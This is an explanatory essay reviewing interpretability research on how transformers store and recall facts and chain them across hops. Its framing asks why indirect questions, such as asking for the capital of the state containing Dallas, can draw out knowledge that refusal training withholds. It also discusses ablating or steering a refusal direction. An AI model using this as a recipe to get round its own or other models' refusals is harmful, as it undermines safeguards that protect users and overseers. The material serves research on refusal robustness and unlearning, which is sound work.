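# How indirect prompts retrieve knowledge that a language model refuses to state

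## Stored facts, trained refusals and the question that links them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It picks up a huge number of facts during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word of a large body of writing. Most developers later add refusal training, which is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline certain requests. This changes how the model replies, but it may not change what the model has stored, since a model that refuses a question will sometimes give the same information, or visibly rely on it, when answering a related one. Refused knowledge is information that a model holds but declines to state when asked for it directly.

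The association hypothesis is one explanation. Language models recall facts by association, so "Dallas" brings up Texas and "Texas" brings up Austin. According to the hypothesis, a related question retrieves the refused fact through ordinary recall without triggering a refusal, because refusal depends only on the form of the request. In this form, the hypothesis is hard to test because it combines several claims about how a model works internally, each of which could be true or false separately.

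### The capital of Texas

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse the question "What is the capital of Texas?" A user then asks the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The Texas question is a direct request because it names the subject and asks for the refused fact. The Dallas question is an indirect request because its answer depends on the refused fact, which the user never asks for outright. Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links Dallas to Austin.

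The Dallas question comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, arrives at "Austin". The refusal is imaginary, since nobody had trained that model to withhold state capitals. The example uses a state capital as the secret because the answer is well known and harmless.

A model can answer an indirect request without writing the name itself. If asked whether the seat of the Texas legislature is north of San Antonio, for example, it can correctly answer yes without writing "Austin". It may still have used the fact that Austin is the capital.

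### From question to answer inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four of them for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector step by step. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write for the vector x at position i roughly as follows:

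x′ = x + Attention(vectors at positions 1 to i)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because its contents accumulate by addition, many researchers suppose that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. If so, one can look for the concept by measuring how far a vector points in that direction, and can also add the concept or remove it.

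In attention, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the Dallas question, the word "capital" comes before "Dallas", so the model can combine the two only at "Dallas" or later. Some of the later positions hold tokens that the user never typed, because chat software wraps each request in a template that puts a few marker tokens between the request and the reply. Arditi and colleagues look for refusal at these positions because the whole request is available there and the model has not yet generated any of its reply.

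After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model outputs one token, appends it to the text and runs again. At the first step of a reply, refusing means that a token such as "I" or "Sorry" outscores "Austin".

### How developers teach refusal

The simplest recipe is supervised fine-tuning. A developer mixes ordinary prompts and answers with prompts that the model should decline, each paired with a refusal, and adjusts the model to make the desired responses more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise, averaged over all the pairs, as

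loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the desired response. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, split the loss in two, with a weight α on the harmful prompts and their refusals and 1 − α on the harmless prompts and their answers.

For the Texas example, x is "What is the capital of Texas?" and the response is something like "I can't assist with that." Neither contains the word "Austin", and the loss does not measure whether the weights still connect Texas with Austin. Training makes "Austin" less likely as the first word only because raising the probability of "I" leaves less for other words.

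Real training sets look much like this. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) draws every refusal from a fixed set of 20 templates, and *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses only 80 harmful requests, eight short refusals and 80 harmless instructions. Longer refusals usually add a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled an older safety dataset and found that most of its refusals decline first and then explain why, but explaining why a subject is off limits still does not address the withheld fact. Developers also need little of this material. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* puts the sufficient share at about 5 per cent of the training pairs. In the openly documented recipe of *Olmo 3* (2025), 89,642 of the 2,268,468 fine-tuning prompts for the smaller reasoning model, about 4 per cent, are safety prompts, and not all of those call for a refusal.

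The requests are mostly direct. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, whose dataset many later projects reused, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) started from 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke bad answers, and had another model write the safe replies. They left out adversarial attacks because direct sensitive questions are the most common kind and anyone can use them to get something harmful out of a model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reprints one example from a later dataset, a question about an actor's home address paired with a refusal on privacy grounds. Like the Texas question, this one names a subject and asks for an attribute. Direct questions are also more practical to cover, because a developer can list the questions that name a forbidden fact but cannot list every question whose answer depends on it.

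Most of the safety prompts are direct, but some are not. More than a third of those in Olmo 3 come from WildGuardMix, and *WildGuard* (2024) describes its training portion as a mixture of direct and adversarial requests. Unlike the Dallas question, however, an adversarial prompt disguises a request.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI had trained its models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead scored the reply itself, multiplying helpfulness by safety, so a clearly unsafe reply gets no reward even if the question sounded innocent. This encourages a model to take account of what it is about to say. An explanation of refusal that fits one generation of models may therefore not fit the next.

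### Refusing, lacking and unlearning a fact

A model's reply may omit "Austin" for different reasons. The model may lack the fact, either because it was absent from the pretraining data or because the model did not retain it. The model may have stored the fact but refuse to state it. Or a developer may have tried to remove the fact through unlearning, which is further training meant to erase specific knowledge.

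The wording of a reply does not show whether a model has forgotten a fact or learned to withhold it. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that a model that no longer gives the original answer may invent others, so it treats forgetting and refusal as separate training goals. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) trains unlearned models towards an honest "I don't know", but a model with perfect recall could learn to say the same thing just as easily. The developer's label can also mislead. *RULE* (2025) presents itself as an unlearning method, but its first stage trains refusals on passages and questions about the target, and a later reinforcement learning stage is meant to generalise to rephrased and indirect references.

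Indirect questions can help show whether a model lacks a fact or only refuses to state it. A model that doesn't know the capital of Texas should do no better when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and might answer Houston. A model that merely refuses the direct question may correctly answer Austin, but so may one whose unlearning failed. A correct answer therefore shows that the model still has the fact, but not whether the developer was trying to remove it or to train a refusal.

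### What would have to be true

The association hypothesis can explain the gap only if the fact survives refusal training, so that something in the trained model still links Texas to Austin. This claim would be doubtful if the trained model failed on indirect requests in the same way as a model that was never exposed to the fact, and if its activations contained no more trace of Austin than that model's. Failing to find a trace with one method would be weaker evidence, since the trace may be in a part of the model that the method doesn't examine.

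The claim also requires indirect requests to reach the fact by the normal recall route. The trained model should answer the Dallas question using the same layers and positions as before refusal training, going from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing the intermediate step. Researchers call this latent multi-hop recall. It would count against the claim if the model still answered "Austin" after its internal representation of Texas was replaced with that of California, or if the components that mattered before training no longer mattered after it. The model may also use a shortcut, connecting "Dallas" directly to "Austin" because the two appeared together so often in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut working alongside the two-step route in the ordinary case, where the model does not refuse.

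The remaining claim is that refusal depends on the request and not on the retrieved fact. Take a model that refuses only to name the capital of Texas, and ask it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then for the capital of the state containing Oakland. If it refuses the first and answers the second, refusal depends on something the model worked out, because neither prompt names a state. A sharper test keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the model's internal representation of the inferred state. If that change turns refusal on or off, the claim is false. The next question would be whether the trigger is the bridge entity, Texas, or the answer, Austin, since the two would call for different remedies.

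Other explanations predict the same outward behaviour:

- Refusal may have attached itself to narrow surface cues, such as the particular words of the training questions; Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for cues of this kind, many of them harmless in themselves.
- The demanded answer format, a single word or a filled-in table, may compete with refusal and win, which is a special case of the conflict between helpfulness and safety that *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) lists among the standing explanations for missed refusals.
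- The model may recognise the forbidden meaning, but only after the point at which it settles whether to refuse.
- The model may rightly judge the indirect request acceptable, so that there is no failure to explain, an objection that Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, puts to the test for harmful requests in softer wording.

The right experiments can distinguish these explanations. If refusal depends only on surface cues, the model should answer a direct question about the capital of Texas in unfamiliar words as readily as it answers the Dallas question. If the required answer format prevents refusal, the model should refuse again once the user allows a free-form reply. If the model recognizes the forbidden meaning too late to refuse, some sign of that meaning should be present inside the model even when it answers.

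The Texas example can represent a withheld fact but not a dangerous one, because a model has no reason to regard Austin as harmful. Real refusals usually concern harm, and *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* cites evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. The harmfulness representation is the internal encoding of whether a request is harmful, as distinct from whether the model will refuse it.

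### Reading a model's activations

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to detect a property in a network's activations, the vectors at a given layer and position. They run many prompts through the network, save one vector x from each, label every prompt, and fit weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trains a refusal probe this way on equal numbers of refused and harmless prompts, and the probe is over 95 per cent accurate on validation examples.

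If a probe for Austin is trained on prompts about Texas with the label "Austin", it need only detect Texas, which the prompt mentions anyway, and it will have learned the fact from the labels. A fairer design trains the probe on the other 49 states to produce a vector for the capital's name, then checks whether its vector for Texas is nearest to Austin. Success shows that the information is present in a form a linear model can use, but not that the network uses it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, warn that probes can learn to rely on features that don't affect the model's own performance.

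The logit lens needs no training. It takes the vector h from a middle layer and applies the unembedding W straight away, as though the remaining layers would add nothing:

logit lens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W

LayerNorm here is the rescaling the model normally applies before its output. This gives a ranking of tokens for each layer and position. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third for the vector at "Tower" in layer 20. For the refused Texas question, one would check whether "Austin" climbs the ranking in the middle layers and "I" overtakes it near the end.

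Such a picture is suggestive and easy to over-read. Middle layers do not have to encode information in the format that the output matrix expects, and in some models the lens mostly returns the input token. The tuned lens corrects for this with a small learned adjustment at each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Researchers choose the matrix A and the offset b so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. When that output is a refusal, fitting pushes the lens toward showing the refusal at early layers and missing the answer. Fitting the lens on the model before refusal training avoids this problem, and Belrose and colleagues found that lenses fitted on a base model carry over well to its fine-tuned versions. With either lens, a later layer may overwrite the top token, and information that the model uses may never reach the top of the ranking.

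### Changing the activations

Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out what information it uses. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run into another to test their effects. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt with the answer of interest, and the researcher saves the activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes a closely matched prompt with a different answer. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved counterpart from the clean run.

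The clean prompt is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the corrupted prompt replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland". The measure is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". All the numbers below are invented.

| Run | Logit of "Austin" | Logit of "Sacramento" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Dallas) | 14.2 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Corrupted (Oakland) | 8.1 | 12.9 | −4.8 |
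| Patched (Oakland, one activation from the Dallas run) | 11.6 | 10.9 | 0.7 |

The score is (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.7 + 4.8) / (5.2 + 4.8) = 5.5 / 10 = 0.55. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Patching this one activation closes a little over half of the gap.

The 5.5 is the sum of a 3.5 rise in the logit for "Austin" and a 2.0 fall in the logit for "Sacramento", so part of the score comes from lowering the wrong answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise checking the individual logits for this reason. A high score can also be trivial. Patching the residual stream at the city's name before the first layer turns Oakland back into Dallas and scores 1. Researchers learn more from how the score changes as they move the patch through the layers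 and along the sentence.

The direction of the copying also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. Suppose the model refuses only when it represents both "Texas" and "capital". In a prompt about the rivers of Ohio, restoring either one alone would not bring back the refusal, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. But corrupting either one in the refused prompt would stop the refusal.

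Patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts. It works well when they differ only in the city named, as with Dallas and Oakland. A refused direct request and an answered indirect one also differ in subject, length and phrasing, so a patch between them transfers those differences along with whatever controls refusal.

Ablation means removing a component or a direction from a model's computation to see what changes. Researchers can replace an activation with zeros or with its average over many prompts, or they can delete a single direction. To delete a direction r of length 1, they replace the activation x with x − (r·x)r, which leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Arditi and colleagues compute a refusal direction by averaging activations over harmful instructions, which their models nearly always refused, and subtracting the average over harmless instructions, which the models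 answered. If a model stops refusing when this direction is deleted but otherwise behaves normally, its refusals depended on the direction. Finding no effect is weaker evidence, because other components can compensate for what was removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components replaced about 70 per cent of what an ablated component had contributed.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction r, in the simplest case by replacing the activation x with x + r. If a model refuses to name the capital of Ohio after this addition, then the direction can produce refusal. This doesn't show that ordinary refusals arise the same way, because a large enough addition can put the network into a state that no real prompt would produce.

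Lindsey and colleagues combine reading with interference on a larger scale. They train a dictionary of 30 million features, which are directions in activation space that respond to recognisable concepts such as Texas or "say a capital". For a given prompt, they graph which features affect which others, then suppress or swap features in the original model to test whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Of the methods covered here, this one comes closest to following a fact from question to answer. However, the graph describes a simplified substitute for the model, and it takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not show why information moved from one position to another. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They offer their published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but do not estimate how common those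 mechanisms are.

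## How a transformer recalls a single fact

A language model given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" will probably continue with "basketball". Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" is enough to identify him, since many people share each name, and the word "sport" comes after both. Most research on recall uses completions like this one. Each fact has a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport of) and an attribute (basketball). Much of the processing happens at the subject's last token, here "Jordan", because that is the earliest position where the model has access to the whole name.

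The usual account, which *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as canonical, runs roughly as follows:

1. Attention in the first layers copies the earlier parts of the name to the subject's last token.
2. MLPs in the early and middle layers add the subject's attributes to the vector there. This stage is fact lookup.
3. Attention carries the relation to the last position of the prompt.
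4. In later layers, attention moves the requested attribute from the subject to the last position, where the model produces its answer. This stage is attribute extraction.

Attention can be this selective because each layer splits it into heads that work in parallel. One head's update to position i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ M)

where xⱼ is the vector at position j. The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and set how much the head draws from each position, which researchers call attending. They vary with the prompt. The matrix M stays fixed after training and determines what the head takes from the positions it attends to. A head whose matrix picks out sports will therefore write "basketball" whenever it attends strongly to "Jordan".

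The representation of the name itself forms gradually. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) copied a vector from one prompt into another that led the model to describe the vector in words. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions referred first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression, and only then to Alexander.

### Restoring a fact to a damaged prompt

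The evidence for fact lookup goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who used a form of activation patching called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements. In the corrupted runs, they added random noise to the subject's token vectors, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one clean activation at a time.

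Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Meng and colleagues also found a strong effect at the last position in the final layers, which was expected so close to the output, but the effect at the subject's last token was a new finding. When they restored only the MLP outputs at that token, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 when they restored only the attention outputs.

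In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector but held the MLPs at that position in their noisy state. In the lowest layers, restoration lost its effect, while in higher layers it worked about as well as before. Restoring the name therefore helps little if the MLPs can't look up the fact, but once they have, recall no longer depends on them. Holding attention in its noisy state produced no such pattern.

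Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that middle-layer MLPs work as a memory that takes in a vector for the subject and returns stored properties. To test this, they changed the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model would give a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard editing benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Hase and colleagues, who changed facts by editing weights outside the places where tracing had located them. An edit can succeed by overriding the fact later in the network or by outweighing it. Causal tracing shows where restoring a clean activation can recover an answer, which need not be where the fact is stored or where an edit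 works best.

### Blocking the path to the answer

This mismatch prompted Geva and colleagues to study how facts move through a model. They tested GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, each on about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly. They stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Cutting off the last position from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 per cent. Cutting it off from the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent at earlier layers. The last position thus receives the relation before it draws on the subject. Geva and colleagues saw this trend whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

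"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" examined what the subject's vector contains by the time the model uses it. For each subject, the paper collected the less common words from Wikipedia passages about it. It then applied the logit lens to the vector at each layer and counted how many of the 50 top-ranked tokens were on that list. At the subject's last token, the share rose to nearly half. For the average of the name's initial token vectors, it was only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J. Zeroing the updates from early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.

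For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure therefore picks up loose associations as well as knowledge.

To study extraction, Geva and colleagues checked whether the top token of any attention update to the last position matched the model's eventual answer. It did for 68.2 per cent of the statements in GPT-2, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP updates. In these cases, the answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the logit-lens reading of the subject's vector, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Attention was therefore promoting a particular attribute rather than passing along the top-ranked token. If refused facts behave the same way, "Austin" could be available at "Texas" even if it ranks low there.

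Attention heads may also store facts themselves. In 30.2 per cent of the extraction cases in GPT-2, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the subject to the attribute.

### Fifteen hundred athletes

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind chose a narrower problem in 2023 to simplify the process. They gave Pythia 2.8B, another open model, the names of 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football, and kept only those for whom the model assigned more than half of its probability to the right sport.

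In this model, attention in the first two layers gathers the parts of the name, and the next five MLPs look up the sport. Attention heads in later layers, above all one in layer 16, then extract the sport. The team replaced all processing at the name from layer 16 onwards with a three-way linear classifier, and accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent. They built this classifier from the weights of the layer-16 head and the unembedding, without training it on athletes, so it could not have learned the sports from labels as an ordinary probe might. The classifier was already about 90 per cent accurate when applied at layer 6.

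In the test most relevant to refusal, the team gave the model only a start marker and an athlete's name, with no question about the sport. Their classifier could still recover the sport from the model's activations at the name's last token, with little loss of accuracy. The model had therefore looked up the sport without being asked.

Choosing among three sports is easier than recalling a capital, and a blind guess is right a third of the time. The team acknowledges that the model may have guessed the sport for some of the 1,500 athletes. Neither point explains how a classifier built from the model's own weights gets 90 per cent right.

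### Several routes to one answer

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, that attribute extraction is more complicated than a single operation that fetches one item. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much each component added to the logit of each possible answer and split a head's contribution by the tokens it drew on.

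Some heads attend mostly to the subject and promote its attributes. Others attend mostly to the relation and promote every answer of the right type, whoever or whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs at the last position also promote answers of the right type. The correct answer wins because it is the one that all of these favour. With invented numbers, the prompt "Texas has its capital in the city of" might work like this:

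| Contribution to the logit | Austin | Houston | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads drawing on "Texas" | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Heads drawing on "capital" | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| MLPs at the last position | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The heads drawing on "capital" score Sacramento slightly higher than other cities, and those drawing on "Texas" give Austin and Houston nearly equal scores. One answer leads clearly only when the scores are added together.

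The heads that read the subject promote facts about it even when those facts are irrelevant to the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring, and it explains why irrelevant facts about a subject appear among a model's highest-ranked tokens. Their hand-written dataset was small, and they counted an answer as correct if it ranked in the top ten. But *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses theory to reach a similar division between heads, with a one-layer model that answers factual prompts by combining one head for the subject and one for the relation.

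Refusal training that only raises the logit of "I" could leave all the separate contributions to "Austin" in place.

### What later work revised

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) confirmed the two-site pattern in every language model tested, with activity at the subject's tokens in early layers and at the last position in middle to late layers. But in vision-language models built on the same language models, the early site was inactive when the models had to recall facts about something in a picture. A model can therefore have a mechanism for looking up facts and still fail to use it when the subject arrives in an unusual form, such as an image.

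The roles of MLPs and attention are less certain. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models mostly followed the earlier pattern, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, restoring early attention had an unusually large effect. Follow-up tests gave conflicting results. Holding the most important MLP layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B in its noisy state removed 83.55 per cent of the recovery, compared with 8.25 per cent for the most important attention layer. But switching off attention over five consecutive early layers substantially reduced the number of related words in the output.

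Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many facts in early attention. But early attention also assembles the name, so switching it off could prevent lookup without removing any stored fact. Storing facts in attention is at least possible in principle. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives two mathematical constructions, one that selects the right attribute with an MLP and one that selects it with attention alone, using a separate head for each relation.

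*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) makes a larger revision by challenging the idea that a fact has one location. The study tested 2,000 prompts on each of two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers froze the vectors at her name after a given layer and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, LLaMA needed no further processing at the subject's name after about layer 5 of 32, and Qwen needed none after about layer 8 of 36.

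They then searched for the smallest set of layers that could produce the answer while the other layers were fed activations from a different subject, such as Bill Gates. The average set contained about six layers in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial token vectors. The sets often skipped layers. In about four-fifths of cases, the search also found another set, usually larger and deeper, that produced the same answer.

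This finding may explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues reported. If several layers must transform the subject in turn, an edit at any necessary step can work, wherever the fact is stored. It also suggests that unlearning aimed at one part of the lookup could leave another route open. Hochman and colleagues caution that they had to force the model to use these alternative routes and do not know whether it uses them in normal operation.

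Other researchers analyse features rather than neurons, because a single MLP neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes a list of neurons a poor description of a fact. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes lookup at "Jordan" this way, using a deliberately idealised picture in which an MLP combines features and then recalls a fact about the result.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared features with neurons in Google's Gemma-2 models. In the 2-billion-parameter model, ablating the most active features in the residual stream after the MLP reduced the probability of the correct answer by 85 per cent in relative terms, compared with 45 per cent for neurons chosen by an established method. This comparison favours features, because the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added. Ablating features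 taken from the MLP alone is a fairer test, and it still caused a fall of 73 per cent. Researchers can therefore intervene on a fact more effectively through features than through neurons, but a strong effect from removing a feature doesn't show that the fact originated there.

### Active before anyone asks

For refusal, when the lookup happens matters more than exactly where. Suppose a prompt begins with "Texas" and only later mentions a capital. Because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the vectors at "Texas" are the same whatever comes next. If the model adds the attribute "Austin" to those vectors, a refusal that depends on the word "capital" can't prevent that and can only affect how later positions use it.

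In the usual question, "What is the capital of Texas?", the request comes before the subject, so the model could in principle use the word "capital" to control what it looks up at "Texas". The athlete experiment shows that lookup can happen without a request, but it doesn't rule out that an earlier request, or an earlier instruction to keep a secret, influences the lookup. Hochman and colleagues saw no strong effect of word order, although few of their prompts put the subject first.

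Refusal training could also alter the early layers, so that "Texas" no longer retrieves Austin in any prompt. The recall experiments cannot rule this out, because they used facts that the models did not refuse to state. Testing it requires probing models that do refuse to state the fact.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues examined what a subject's vector contains by copying it out of its original prompt and into a new one, such as "The capital of X is", in place of X. Across twelve factual and commonsense tasks, this recovered attributes better than trained probes did on six and about as well on five. But a correct answer would not prove that the vector already contained "Austin", because the vector might only identify Texas, and the remaining layers could then look up the capital.

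### Recall has a direction

A model that learns "A is B" may fail to produce A when given B, a finding that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. This suggests that a model cannot always move freely between associated items.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces the reversal curse to next-token training. The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" trains the model to predict "Austin" after "Texas", but does not directly train it to predict "Texas" after "Austin". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained in only one direction scores the right answer to the reverse question no higher than the wrong ones.

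To get from "Texas" to "Austin", the model looks up facts at "Texas" and an attention head extracts "Austin". Strengthening this route does not strengthen a route from "Austin" to "Texas", so it is unsurprising that a model can recall a fact in one direction but not in reverse. Chughtai and colleagues add that models generally represent a word differently as input and as output, though they describe their evidence on reversal as indirect.

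Other training methods can improve reverse recall, such as hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found across four benchmarks that this works only when the words the model learns to predict include the item to be recalled. Even then, probes suggested that the model stored the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact it could recall either way.

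A model's training data mentions a well-known capital both before and after the name of its state or country, but it may present an obscure fact in only one order. An indirect request that relies on the other order could then fail even without refusal training, so experimenters need to check that the model could answer the same request before that training. The Dallas question avoids this problem if the model has learned to go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but the model still has to combine the two steps.

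## How models chain facts without writing the intermediate step

To answer the Dallas question, a model has to use the result of one lookup as the subject of the next. If state(x) stands for the state that contains city x, and capital(y) for the capital of state y, the question asks for

capital(state(Dallas)) = capital(Texas) = Austin

Researchers call each of these lookups a hop. "Texas", the bridge entity, doesn't appear in the prompt, and a model that must answer immediately can't write it down first. The model has to derive it internally, early enough for the remaining layers to use it. Models often fail at this even when they can state both facts separately.

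### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". They grouped the features behind this answer by meaning. Some groups represent things mentioned or implied in the prompt, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital". Others push the model towards an output, such as "say a capital" and "say Austin". In their graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly activate "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

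Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states instead. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer answered with capitals. The model therefore works out the state separately from the type of answer to give, much as the heads for subject and relation contribute separately when it recalls a single fact.

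Lindsey and colleagues tested the bridge entity most directly by swapping it. They first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with "California" where "Texas" had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". If the answer had depended only on the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", swapping the state features would not have changed it.

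The swap shows that the two-step route can determine the answer, but not how much each route contributes when the model runs without intervention. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and they had to activate them more strongly for places that were not US states. The method also guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the inhibition tests, because it holds features in the earlier layers at their altered values. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's answers, which don't have this problem.

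The two routes could affect refusal differently. The two-step route activates both "Texas" and "capital" inside the model, so it can trigger a refusal that responds to that combination. The shortcut could produce "Austin" without activating the combination, and so without triggering the refusal.

### An early hop and a late one

A single prompt cannot show how models usually chain facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps in six open models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where John Lennon is the bridge entity and Yoko Ono is the answer.

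To reduce the influence of shortcuts, they discarded any question that the model still answered correctly after they deleted part of it. The shortened question "The spouse of the performer is" detects whether a model is guessing a famous person, and "The spouse of Imagine is" detects whether it connects the song directly to Yoko Ono. They then compared the remaining questions that a model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly by itself.

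Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to have each model convert its own internal vectors into text. At the last token of the song's title, the text included the bridge entity in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the model and whether it had answered correctly. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at that token at layer 7.7 on average when the model answered correctly. The answer first appeared at the last position of the prompt at layer 16.9. Between these two stages, mostly in the middle layers, information moved from the title to the last position.

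The second hop works differently from the first. The model looks up facts about "Imagine" at the title's own tokens, but the prompt has no token for John Lennon, so the model has to look up his wife somewhere else. When Geva and colleagues studied single facts in GPT-2, attention updates at the last position matched the answer about twice as often as MLP updates did. For correctly answered two-hop questions, Biran and colleagues found that MLP updates matched more often in all six models. In LLaMA 2 13B, an MLP update matched the answer in 68.5 per cent of cases and an attention update in 28.8 per cent. The two studies used different models, but we would expect this contrast if MLPs look up the second fact at the last position.

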